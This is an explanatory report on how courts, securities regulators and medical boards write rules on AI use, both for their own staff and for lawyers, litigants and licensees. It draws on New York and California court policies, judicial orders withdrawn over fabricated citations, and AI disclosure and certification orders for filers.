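# Regulating AI use by institutions and by the people who deal with them

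## Whom an institution can bind, and by what authority

Courts, securities regulators and medical boards have begun to write rules on the use of artificial intelligence (AI), and most of these rules bind some people but not others. Suppose a court clerk in New York, a lawyer and a person suing without a lawyer all use the same public chatbot on the same case. The clerk may not upload any document from the court file, even a public one, under the policy announced in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). The other two may use the chatbot to write their papers, and each vouches for the contents by signing. But only the lawyer is also bound by the profession's rules of conduct under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026).

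A chatbot is a form of generative AI. New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), defines generative AI as a program trained on large datasets that generates text or other content in response to a user's prompts. Most such programs write by repeatedly predicting the next word, so they sometimes invent a case or statute. A fabricated citation is a reference to a case or source that does not exist. Lawyers usually call it a hallucination, though the committee thinks "confabulation" would be more accurate. An AI agent can also take actions with some autonomy, such as filing a form or placing a trade. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. The provider of an AI system is the company that builds or supplies it.

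A staff rule is a rule on AI use that binds an institution's own judges, officials and employees. An outsider is anyone who deals with the institution without working for it, such as a litigant, an investor or a patient. Some outsiders, such as doctors and brokerage firms, are licensees, which means they need the institution's permission to practise or trade and can lose it. A self-represented litigant ("pro se" in American usage) goes to court without a lawyer and so has no licence that a court could take away.

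### Four groups, four kinds of power

Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker*, an index of American court orders and policies on generative AI, separates rules for litigants and attorneys from policies for judges and court staff. This basic division groups lawyers with litigants, although a court has much more control over lawyers, and it leaves out the companies that provide the tools. An institution may want to govern four groups: its staff, its licensees, the other people who deal with it, and the providers.

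An institution's authority over its staff comes from employing and supervising them. An employer can choose the software, require training and discipline people who ignore the instructions. In New York, a supervisor can forbid a tool for a particular task even after the court system's technology division has approved it. Judges are harder to bind this way than clerks. A federal district judge holds office for life, and no manager can dismiss one. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), which runs the federal courts' central administration, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its interim AI guidance contained "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that they verify its output. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use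 Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). New York's policy, by contrast, binds both judges and clerks, so whether a rule for staff also applies to judges depends on the court system.

A regulator's authority over licensees comes from the licence. A state medical board, for example, can attach conditions to a doctor's licence, suspend it or revoke it. This power covers all of a licensee's work, including consultations and trades that the regulator does not see at the time. It also threatens the licensee's livelihood, whereas a court sanction often costs only money. The power stops at the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not, because someone who never needed a licence has none to lose.

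The court that discovers a lawyer's false filing may not be the body that licensed the lawyer. A federal judge can punish the lawyer directly through the contempt power or the rules of procedure. The judge can also refer the matter to the state authorities for discipline that affects the lawyer's right to practise elsewhere. The Administrative Office lists such a referral among the "appropriate action" open to judges.

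A court's authority over other outsiders comes from its jurisdiction over a case or a filing. The main example is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs a pleading or motion affirms that it serves no improper purpose and has a basis in existing law or a non-frivolous argument, and a judge can sanction either of them if that is untrue. This duty is technology-neutral, meaning it applies whatever tool the signer used. A court that wants more can add a disclosure rule, which requires people to say whether AI was used to prepare a document, or a certification rule, which requires them to declare that someone has checked the AI-assisted content. Rule 11 covers both kinds of signer, but the New York committee observed that self-represented litigants may not know all the rules that bind lawyers, and that some of those rules may not apply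 to them.

A judge with jurisdiction over a case can also impose duties on the people in it. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes one example, the trademark dispute *Airbnb v. Tillman*. A protective order required any party who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards in writing beforehand. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, gave an AI agent access to a folder on his own computer that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026 the magistrate judge held that giving access amounted to submission, barred him from using AI on that material and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. She refused to ban his use of AI across the whole case. The court needed no licence or new statute because Tillman was a party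 bound by its order. The protective order does not govern his use of an agent on his own tax records.

Regulators don't have the kind of authority over every investor or patient that a court has over the parties to a pending case. American securities law partly makes up for this with statutes against fraud and market manipulation, which apply to people who trade whether or not they hold a licence. Medical boards have less authority over patients, and a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash breaks none of their rules.

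Providers are the hardest group for an institution to bind. Tillman told Airbnb that he could delete his own folder but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". The judge had power over Tillman, but the company running those systems was not a party to the case. A court can subpoena a provider or hear a claim against it, but setting standards for the provider's product generally takes a statute, and often a different agency to enforce it.

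Institutions can, however, bargain over the tools they buy for themselves, and they routinely do. New York's policy for court staff allows confidential material only in a "private model", defined as one that the court system controls and that shares no data with a public model. Its list of approved products also specifies where several of them must run. A provider that wants the court's business accepts such terms, while litigants get the terms of service that come with their accounts.

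| Institution | Staff | Licensees | Other outsiders | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges and clerks: employment, supervision, conduct rules | Lawyers: admission to practise, professional discipline | Litigants: jurisdiction over the case or filing | No general power; contract for the court's own tools |
| Securities regulators | Officials and examiners: employment, supervision | Brokerage firms and investment advisers: registration | Investors: statutes against fraud and manipulation | Statute, if the provider's business falls inside the perimeter; contract for the regulator's own tools |
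| Medical boards | Board members and employees: appointment, employment | Doctors: licence | Patients: none over their own use of AI | No general power; contract for the board's own tools |

### Why a staff rule comes sooner

An institution can usually bind its staff within weeks of deciding to. Binding the public takes longer because the law requires more steps. For American federal agencies, section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code separates the two cases. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* includes the full section.

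If the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, wants to stop its own examiners from pasting inspection files into public chatbots, section 553 allows the instruction to take effect immediately, because the section exempts "a matter relating to agency management or personnel". To impose the same prohibition on every brokerage firm, the Commission must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving its legal authority and the substance of the proposal or the issues involved. It must take written comments from anyone interested, consider them, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. The rule ordinarily cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. An agency may skip steps for good cause, but it must state its reasons.

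It is reasonable on the whole that an agency can instruct its own staff more freely than it can bind outside firms. It knows how its examiners work, bears the consequences of its own mistakes, and can withdraw a bad instruction the next day. It knows much less about what happens inside several thousand firms, and they bear the consequences if it guesses wrong. Nobody at those firms agreed to take orders from the agency as its employees did, and the comment period is their chance to object before a rule binds them.

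Procedural rules fall less clearly between these two cases. Section 553 also exempts "rules of agency organization, procedure, or practice" from notice and comment, and some procedural rules plainly bind outsiders, such as a rule on the format of an application. An agency could argue that a requirement to disclose AI use in an application is procedural too, but it is uncertain how far that argument would succeed. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, remarked in *The Procedural and Practice Rule Exemption from the APA Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Requirements* (1992) that there had been less debate about what counts as a rule of organisation, which leaves "procedure" and "practice" as the contested words. An agency could also present a restriction on applicants as a personnel matter, by instructing staff to return every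 AI-written application. The whole burden would still fall on applicants, and the agency should expect a challenge.

None of this governs the courts, which make rules by their own procedures. Under the statutes collected in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rules of Courts* (2023), a federal court other than the Supreme Court must give public notice and an opportunity for comment before it adopts a rule for the conduct of its business. If the need is immediate, it may adopt the rule first and take comments promptly afterwards. National rules of procedure and evidence take longer to make. Committees of judges and lawyers draft them, generally in open meetings, and the Supreme Court sends them to Congress by 1 May, to take effect no earlier than 1 December. A rule may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right", so a court cannot use its procedural rules to write a general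 law of AI. State courts and state medical boards follow state law.

New York allows an unusually direct comparison of speed, because one committee drafted both of its policies. The staff policy went to judicial leaders and senior administrators for revisions and took effect on its release on 10 October 2025, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025). The committee finished its proposal on court papers that same month. The courts' Administrative Board approved the proposal for public comment in November, and comments closed on 29 December. The chief administrative judge signed the order on 25 March 2026, and it came into force on 1 June. The policy on court papers therefore took effect almost eight months after the staff policy, although it mostly restates duties filers already had.

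The gap is far wider at the federal level, though the comparison is rougher. The Administrative Office set up its AI task force in 2025 and circulated the guidance for judges and staff on 31 July that year. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert, is still a draft. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes three years of research on AI evidence, publication of the draft rule in August 2025, and a decision in May 2026 to recommend no action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Rule 707 has taken longer partly because it would decide what a jury may hear, whereas the guidance only makes recommendations.

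The proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most commenters thought the draft's phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee's new version refers to artificial intelligence instead. Some also asked for a notice requirement, and the new version requires a party to notify its opponent before offering such evidence. Commenters disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. A few saw nothing to fix, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence was already being introduced without experts, especially in criminal cases. An institution writing rules for its own staff rarely has to settle such a dispute before it acts.

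Judges can bind outsiders faster, through rules for their own courtrooms or orders in individual cases. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), a few New York judges had imposed requirements on AI-assisted papers through their individual rules before the statewide policy existed, and they keep that discretion under it. In *Tillman*, the judge voiced her view of the agent's access at a conference on 8 September and entered an interim restriction on 7 October. But acting judge by judge leads to inconsistency. The New York committee complained that individual rules in the federal courts had become hard for practitioners to track, and that many were vague or overbroad.

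Several positions follow from this distribution of power, and an institution can hold more than one of them:

- An institution should bind its own staff first, since it already has the authority and its staff exercise the public power.
- A court should hold everyone who files to the same duty, because a fabricated citation wastes the same time whoever signed the page.
- A regulator should concentrate on licensees, who have a licence to lose and whose work it can supervise.
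- Technology-neutral duties already cover outsiders well enough, and special AI rules mostly add paperwork.
- An institution that receives too many AI-written requests should limit how many it accepts and leave the choice of tool alone.
- Legislatures should place duties on providers, who control parts of the system that no user can inspect.

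## The case for binding the institution's own staff first

The argument for starting with staff is that their mistakes can carry the institution's authority. A fabricated citation in a lawyer's brief misinforms the judge, but both the judge and the opposing lawyer have a chance to catch it. If the citation ends up in the judge's order, people have to obey that order until somebody gets it corrected. Courts can evict tenants and jail defendants, securities regulators can shut firms out of the market, and medical boards can end careers. On this view, an institution should check its own staff's work before checking the work of outsiders.

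Staff also handle other people's confidential information. A woman who pastes her medical history into a chatbot while preparing her own lawsuit risks her own privacy, but a court clerk who pastes in the same records risks the woman's privacy, probably without her knowledge. She may also have had no choice about giving the records to the court.

An institution can also prevent mistakes by its own staff, because it controls their software and training and a supervisor can read their work before it goes out. It can't do this for outsiders who use AI at home. And a court that fines lawyers for inventing authorities is in an awkward position if its own orders contain fabricated material, as orders from two federal courts did in the summer of 2025.

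### The Neals and Wingate rulings

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities class action against the drug company CorMedix. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that takes effect before a full hearing, in a suit by the Jackson Federation of Teachers against the state's attorney general and others. Staff in both chambers had used generative AI. The errors in the two rulings included misquotations of state law, references to people with no part in the case and invented quotations from defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

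Both judges later explained themselves in letters to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Chambers policy and the intern's law school both already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but Neals had announced the chambers ban only by word of mouth. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Both chambers normally put drafts through several rounds of review, including cite checking, but in each case an early draft went onto the docket without that review. By the judges' accounts, neither the intern nor the clerk gave the tool any confidential material.

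The parties caught the errors. A lawyer for CorMedix listed those in Neals's opinion in a letter of 22 July, more than three weeks after the opinion came out, and Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that the letter did not mention AI. In Mississippi, the defendants asked the court to clarify its order, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. Neals filed a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the suit, so the errors don't seem to have changed the result there. Wingate described the mistakes in the Mississippi order as failures to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning.

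The faulty versions could still have done damage, because people cite bad opinions as law, which they don't do with bad briefs. Both judges took them off the public docket so that no one, including self-represented litigants, would cite them in later cases.

Each judge then tightened the rules in chambers. Neals put the ban in writing and applied it to both clerks and interns. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal research database, and attach it to the final version. Neither judge needed a hearing or anyone's consent, which is much of the appeal of a staff rule.

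Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to both judges on 6 October after press reports about the orders. When he released their replies, he called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies" from the judiciary. At that point the judiciary had interim guidance, issued on 31 July, about a week after both courts had withdrawn their orders. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told Grassley that the guidance recommends extreme caution in using AI on novel legal questions and recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. It also encourages courts to define the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools, and states that judges and staff are accountable for any work they do with AI.

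The courts declined to share the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, so outsiders know it mainly through that letter and a passage Neals quoted. It is strange to keep secret a document meant to protect public confidence in the courts. The secrecy also means that a litigant who suspects a chambers of misusing AI can't tell what the chambers was supposed to do.

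Neals called his ban a stopgap until formal, universal policies arrived, but those have been slow to come. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas, said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that "there are no standards right now" and that the federal courts were working ad hoc.

### New York's policy, rule by rule

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) binds all judges and nonjudicial employees. It covers everything they do on a court-owned device and all court work they do on any device, so a clerk who drafts a court memo on her own phone at home has to follow it. It also forbids using AI on a court device for personal purposes. The scope clause doesn't mention interns, so whether it would cover someone like the intern in the CorMedix case probably depends on whether an intern counts as an employee.

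Staff may use only the generative AI products that the courts' technology division has approved. In October 2025, the approved private tools, which the court system buys and manages, included Microsoft's Copilot Chat and a set of Azure services for developers. The approved public tools included the free version of ChatGPT, with paid subscriptions prohibited, and specialist products for programmers and translators. More than 200 judges and employees tested Copilot Chat for two months and gave mostly positive feedback. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence said that the courts could reconsider ChatGPT's place on the list once everyone had Copilot Chat.

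No AI product for legal research appeared on the list, although the court system had tried four of them in the summer of 2024. Most of the nearly 100 participants wanted the courts to buy the Lexis and Westlaw products. They thought the time saved on preliminary research would make up for the time spent correcting errors. The Lexis product then passed the technology division's security review, but the Westlaw product failed because it did not run in a secure government cloud. A judge choosing a product alone would be unlikely to discover that, which is a fair argument for having one office vet tools for everybody.

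Nobody may use a generative AI product for court work before completing an initial training course, and continuing training follows. The committee chose two videos for the first round. This is more than most courts require. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state court system that had specifically mandated AI training for judicial officers. It apparently overlooked New York, whose policy explicitly does so.

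The confidentiality rules are the strictest part of the policy. Staff may enter confidential material only into a private model, and even party names and docket numbers count as confidential. The ban on uploading court filings covers public ones too, because a judge may later seal the record or a lawyer may have failed to black out something sensitive before filing. In either case the public could already have seen the information, but the policy treats entering it into a public model as making the exposure permanent.

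Under the policy, anyone who produces a document with generative AI must thoroughly review it and revise it as needed to make it accurate and free of bias. The policy also warns that general-purpose programs, public or private, "are not suitable for legal writing and legal research". But that warning is in an explanatory section, and the policy says its mandatory requirements are in a different one. A clerk who asks Copilot Chat for case law is therefore ignoring clear advice but may not be breaking a rule.

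Specialist research tools need checking too. The committee cited 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, which found false or unsupported statements in 17% of answers from the Lexis product and 33% from Westlaw's. The products have changed since then, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rates, but the duty to verify doesn't depend on them.

Under the last provision, a supervisor may still forbid a tool that the technology division has approved, because approval means only that the product is "safe to use from a technological standpoint", not that it suits a particular job. Copilot Chat might keep a sealed custody file secure and still be the wrong tool to summarise it for a judge deciding where a child will live. A central office can assess security once for thousands of people, but only somebody who knows the case can judge whether to trust a summary of it.

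In the two federal incidents, this policy would have barred Wingate's clerk from opening Perplexity for court work, because Perplexity is not on the list. The free version of ChatGPT is on the list, so if the policy covered Neals's intern, and the intern had done the training and typed in nothing from the case, the only breach would have been failing to review the output. An approved-tools list is good at controlling where data goes, but it does much less to keep fabricated citations out of an opinion. For that, New York relies on people checking their work, as the federal chambers did.

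### California's different rule for judges

California sets minimum requirements statewide and lets each court write its own policy. Rule 10.430, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), required any state court that did not prohibit generative AI to adopt a use policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must keep nonpublic information out of public AI systems and prohibit uses that unlawfully discriminate. It must also require reasonable steps to verify output and to remove biased or harmful content. Courts may go further or ban the technology altogether. Sawicki (2026) reported in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* that most of the 58 superior courts, the state's trial courts, decided to allow it.

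The rule defines court staff to include contractors, volunteers and anyone else working on the court's behalf, which would plainly cover an intern. It also requires disclosure, which New York's staff policy does not. If a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, the court must label it and identify the system. The word "entirely" makes this a small duty, since an AI-generated press release that a clerk has lightly edited probably needs no label.

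The rule binds judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role, such as running the court. A separate text, Standard 10.80, applies when they decide cases. It covers mostly the same topics but uses "should" where the rule uses "must". On disclosure, it recommends only that judges consider whether to tell the public.

If a research attorney uses AI to draft a memo for an opinion, the attorney must take reasonable steps to verify it, because the court's policy covers staff use for any purpose. The standard for judges expressly includes material prepared by others, but it uses "should" rather than "must", so the judge who decides the case has a weaker duty to verify the memo. This is probably because a council that sets administrative rules will hesitate to interfere with judicial independence by directing how a judge reaches a decision, and because the state's code of judicial ethics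 still applies. But the case for regulating staff first began with coercive power, which in a court belongs mostly to the judge. New York's policy is more consistent because it puts judges and clerks under the same mandatory rules.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs its own use of AI mainly by keeping track of systems. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to publish plans for managing AI, and *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025) sets out the SEC's. Staff use large language models through secure internal environments, and the agency vets and licenses the tools. The SEC also set up a governance group, which the budget office did not require, to advise its chief AI officer. The group includes the heads of information, security and data, and the senior privacy official.

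The main tool for accountability is an inventory. Each division reports how it uses AI, and the agency publishes the list, except for uses it has legal grounds to withhold. The SEC planned to require every division to certify annually that its list was complete and that it had correctly identified "high-impact" uses, the budget office's category for AI that needs extra safeguards.

Much of this was still only planned in September 2025. The chief officer was drafting a risk framework for the whole agency, and staff meanwhile had guidance on "discrete aspects of AI usage". When asked what controls kept non-compliant high-impact AI from reaching the public, the SEC said it planned to evaluate its controls. Staff could take training online, but the plan did not require them to do so in order to use the tools, whereas New York does.

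The agency's current public page, SEC (2024), which it last reviewed in October 2026, replaces "artificial intelligence" almost everywhere with "super intelligence". Valerie Szczepanik, who wrote the 2025 plan as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, is now Chief Super Intelligence Officer. The change is only in the label, as the page still offers the 2025 plan and inventory. It also describes a task force that the SEC created in August 2025 to speed up adoption. The task force's duties include removing barriers to progress, focusing on the most beneficial applications, and maintaining governance. Because it both promotes and governs AI use, it can't be much of an independent check, though combining the two jobs isn't necessarily a mistake, since the people deploying a system know it best.

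An inventory and a conduct rule address different problems. If an SEC division starts using a model to sort investors' tips, the public should be able to learn of it from the agency's list. The list would not show that an examiner had pasted inspection notes into a chatbot on a personal phone, because no division would know to report it. New York's policy forbids the equivalent in its courts but gives the public no list of what the courts use AI for.

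### Medical boards

No state medical board appears to have published a rule on its own staff's use of AI in licensing doctors or investigating complaints. The boards' public work on AI is about doctors. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), for example, reviews a bill on AI in clinics and hospitals and restates existing law for physicians, but doesn't cover the board's own use of AI. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) lists sanctions up to the loss of a medical licence, a penalty for doctors rather than board employees. The national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026), formed a workgroup in May to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI in the practice of medicine.

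This is only tentative evidence of a gap, because institutions often don't publish their internal policies. Citizen Portal's *DCA demos chatbot proof‑of‑concept* reports that an official from California's Department of Consumer Affairs, which includes the state's medical board, told a board meeting that the department had acceptable-use policies and staff training for generative AI. That account is a machine-written summary of the meeting, so it is weak support for any detail. Another machine-written summary, Citizen Portal's *AI Revolutionizes Medical Complaint Processing and Standard of Care* (2024), reports that the medical board discussed an AI assistant for complaint intake in August 2024.

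If boards adopt such assistants, the argument for a staff rule is especially strong for them. Complaint files contain patients' records. A tool that wrongly marks a complaint as minor could leave a dangerous doctor in practice, and the patient who complained may never learn why nothing happened. In court, an opposing party reads the order and has every reason to look for mistakes, but nobody does this when a complaint is closed at intake.

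### Who checks that staff comply

New York's policy names no one to monitor compliance and sets no penalty for breaking it. Supervisors presumably enforce it like any other workplace rule. The advisory committee's 2026 agenda includes the question of whether the courts "can and should develop a system for monitoring and evaluating" how personnel use AI. In January the committee was monitoring feedback from the people who had tested Copilot Chat, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). Feedback about whether people like a tool won't reveal who is using a forbidden one.

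The best evidence on how much supervisors know comes from the federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those who answered a question about AI policy, 24.1% had no official one in their chambers, more than four months after the interim guidance and weeks after the Neals and Wingate letters became public. Another 20.4% formally prohibited AI, 17.6% discouraged it, and a third permitted it. About 61% said that the court administration had offered no training or that they weren't sure whether it had.

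Several judges did not know whether their staff used AI. One described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write its own version. The AI version cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

A survey with a 22% response rate can't establish exact proportions, and judges with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer. The categories are also imprecise. Some judges who chose "formally prohibited" let clerks use the AI features in Westlaw, and some with "no official policy" had firm unwritten ones. Even so, a supervisor who doesn't know which tools the staff use can't enforce a list of approved ones, and the problem is unlikely to be limited to the judges who admitted it.

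Bans may make this worse if they teach people to keep quiet. Judge Goddard, who uses AI for tasks up to and including first drafts of orders, told Bloomberg Government that students now arriving in chambers learned to write with generative AI and may assume they can use it there too. She has written guidelines for her own chambers. Neals's experience fits her warning, since an oral ban did not stop an intern who was also bound by a law school policy. It is unclear whether a written ban would have.

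Some breaches are also harder to detect than others. A fabricated citation in an order appears on the public docket, where a motivated opponent can look it up, which is how both federal errors surfaced. If a clerk pastes a sealed file into a public chatbot, the finished work shows no trace of it, and the person whose secrets leaked has no way of finding out. The technical setup matters more than the written rule for this second kind of breach. Staff have little reason to use a public tool if the court gives them a private one that is good enough for the job. New York's Copilot Chat rollout is therefore arguably a more important safeguard than the prohibition it accompanies, although it can't stop anyone from using a public chatbot on a personal phone.

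### Material that arrives from outside

A staff rule does not change what outsiders submit. New York's policy governs how a clerk handles a brief once the court has it, but not whether the lawyer or litigant who wrote it checked the citations. Neals and Wingate both told the Administrative Office that they had no rules on litigants' use of AI.

Some staff rules also help with outside material. Wingate's requirement to print every cited case would expose a fabricated citation that had reached the draft order, whether it came from a clerk's chatbot or a party's brief. A list of approved tools would not. A court worried about fabrications from either source therefore gets more from a duty to check the result than from control over software. One judge in the survey applied a single informal policy of this kind to both clerks and lawyers, who can use AI, search Google or call a cousin, as long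 as the arguments have merit and the cases exist.

But court staff have to do the checking, and it takes time. A person with a chatbot can produce a long brief in minutes, while a clerk still has to look up each authority, and the growth in AI-written filings adds to that work. Some chambers in the survey had begun using AI to spot problems in filed briefs. New York's confidentiality rule limits this, because a clerk may not upload a filed brief to a public model, even to check whether its cases are real. The clerk could use the private tool, but the policy warns against relying on general-purpose programs for legal research. Strict rules for staff can therefore slow a court's response to outsiders' careless use of AI.

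### Why staff rules still tend to come first

In April 2024, the New York State Unified Court System set up the committee that drafted its staff policy, which took effect a year and a half later. The eight-month gap between New York's two policies reflects time saved at the end of that process, because the staff policy needed no public comment.

California offers a check on this explanation because it did consult the public on its staff rule. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025) set a comment deadline of 17 April 2025, and the rule came into force four and a half months later, on 1 September. New York's rule for court papers came into force five months after its comment deadline. A rule for staff may therefore take about as long as a rule for outsiders once a court system decides to consult. Two rules are a small sample, but they suggest that much of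 New York's gap came from the choice of procedure, which a court can usually make only when the rule is for its own people.

With court papers, the New York committee also had to decide first whether any new rule was necessary, since whoever signs a paper already vouches for its contents. It concluded that a ban would be hard to apply, because people can use AI without knowing it, and would rule out many legitimate uses. These concerns didn't prevent it from giving staff a short list of permitted products. Employees who can't use their favourite chatbot at work still have a job and an approved alternative, while a litigant without a lawyer may have no help besides a chatbot.

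Staff rules are also easier to keep current. New York's list includes a notice that it will change and that users should check it regularly. The October 2025 version needs updating because it describes both ChatGPT and Copilot Chat as running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded several times. The technology division can update an appendix at any time, but a court that had written product names into a rule for the public might have to consult again before changing them.

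At least four other states had adopted similar guidelines in the year before New York's courts announced their AI policy, according to PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025). Institutions start with their staff partly because the stakes are high and partly because that is easiest. Ease would still be a reason to start there even if most of the harm came from outside.

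## Rules for everyone who files in court

Even a court that carefully regulates its own staff's use of AI has to deal with whatever lawyers and litigants file. Some judges require everyone who files, lawyer or not, to make a disclosure or certification about AI. Others think the signature already required on a paper is enough. Both groups agree that nobody may cite an invented case, but they disagree about whether a court gains anything by asking filers how they wrote the paper.

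### Judge Starr's certificate and what followed

Judges began writing AI-specific rules after *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in New York. On 27 May 2023 the New York Times reported that a federal judge had ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to show why the court should not impose sanctions for papers full of citations to nonexistent cases. The cases had come from ChatGPT. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders*, trace the judicial response to that report.

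Later that month Brantley Starr, a federal district judge in Texas, issued a standing order, a set of instructions for every case before a particular judge. Everyone who appeared before him, including self-represented litigants, had to file a certificate at the outset promising either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted, using printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr would strike filings from anyone who did not file the certificate. He accepted in the order that chatbots had uses in law, such as drafting discovery requests, but said legal briefing was not one of them because "they make stuff up—even quotes and citations". He also objected that chatbots, unlike lawyers, are not bound by an oath to set biases aside.

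The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence reprinted Starr's order in Appendix 8 of its report, a study of such rules with 90 entries. Starr required one promise per case, and later rules in the study require more. From September 2023, the federal bankruptcy court in western Oklahoma, which quoted Starr's passage about oaths, required an attestation with every AI-assisted document, naming the program and the passages it had drafted. Starr's own district then adopted a rule for all its judges, under which a brief must disclose generative AI on its first page. A party who files without the disclosure certifies that no part of the brief came from generative AI, so someone who has never heard of the rule can certify something false without knowing it.

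A current example is General Order 210 of the federal bankruptcy court in San Diego. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all pleadings, motions and other papers (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings*, 2025). On the accompanying form, CSD 5013, *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), the filer names the programs used and certifies having checked the document for factual and legal accuracy by "reliable means outside of AI", such as print reporters or a legal database. The filer therefore can't rely on a second chatbot for this check. Either the lawyer or the party can sign, so people without lawyers can use the form too. The filer doesn't have to identify which passages the program wrote.

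What filers must disclose is also hard to define. The form covers content that a program creates in response to a prompt, including later additions to a draft. It typically leaves out spell checkers, grammar checkers, paraphrasing tools and "text polishers". If a debtor writes a paragraph and asks ChatGPT to make it clearer, the result is both new text generated from a prompt and a polished paraphrase of the debtor's own writing. Filling in the form is safer, but an honest filer could reasonably decide not to.

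The Santa Clara County Superior Court, a California state court, requires disclosure of AI use much more selectively. Its *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* requires disclosure only for ex parte material, which a judge considers without hearing from the other side. The rule's examples include search warrant affidavits, declarations in support of wiretaps and requests for restraining orders. Anyone who files anything still certifies its accuracy, and anyone who used generative AI must review the output and take reasonable steps to correct it.

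The rule gives no reason for singling out these papers, but a good one is that no opponent can look up the citations or contest the facts before the judge signs, as one could in ordinary litigation. By the time anyone can object to a warrant, the police may have searched the house. Santa Clara's rule also covers text, recordings and images produced by any machine-learning tool, not just chatbots. A police officer who submits an AI-drafted statement of probable cause has to disclose that, and a woman who attaches an automatic transcript of a threatening voicemail to her request for protection probably does too.

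### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

Courts tend to describe the purpose of these rules in general terms, which are harder to assess than specific benefits. For example, the Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants, aims at "transparency, accountability, and the fair administration of justice".

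One reason to require a form about AI is that people who fill it in learn, while there is still time to check their filing, that the court has had trouble with AI. Lawyers have heard this many times, but a tenant fighting an eviction may not have, and a brief written by a chatbot looks authoritative. However, the form only warns people who know about it, and the filers who most need the warning are the least likely to have read a judge's standing orders.

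Disclosure also makes it easier to trace how a filing was written. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, calls detection software notoriously inaccurate and notes that a skilled user can edit out the usual signs of machine prose. The best evidence is a record of the process, such as draft histories and prompt logs. Asking the filer is easier than reconstructing that record. Some judges in the Northern District of California also require lawyers to keep every prompt in case it becomes relevant.

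Certification can also deter carelessness, because a lawyer who signs a specific statement that someone has checked every citation will find it harder to plead an oversight later. The *Standing Order* for one courtroom in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia requires filers who used AI to certify under penalty of perjury that they have independently reviewed the document. It adds that mistake, lack of technical expertise and shortage of time are typically no excuse, for lawyers or for people representing themselves. A false certification could be a crime as well as a breach of court rules if the filer knew it was false.

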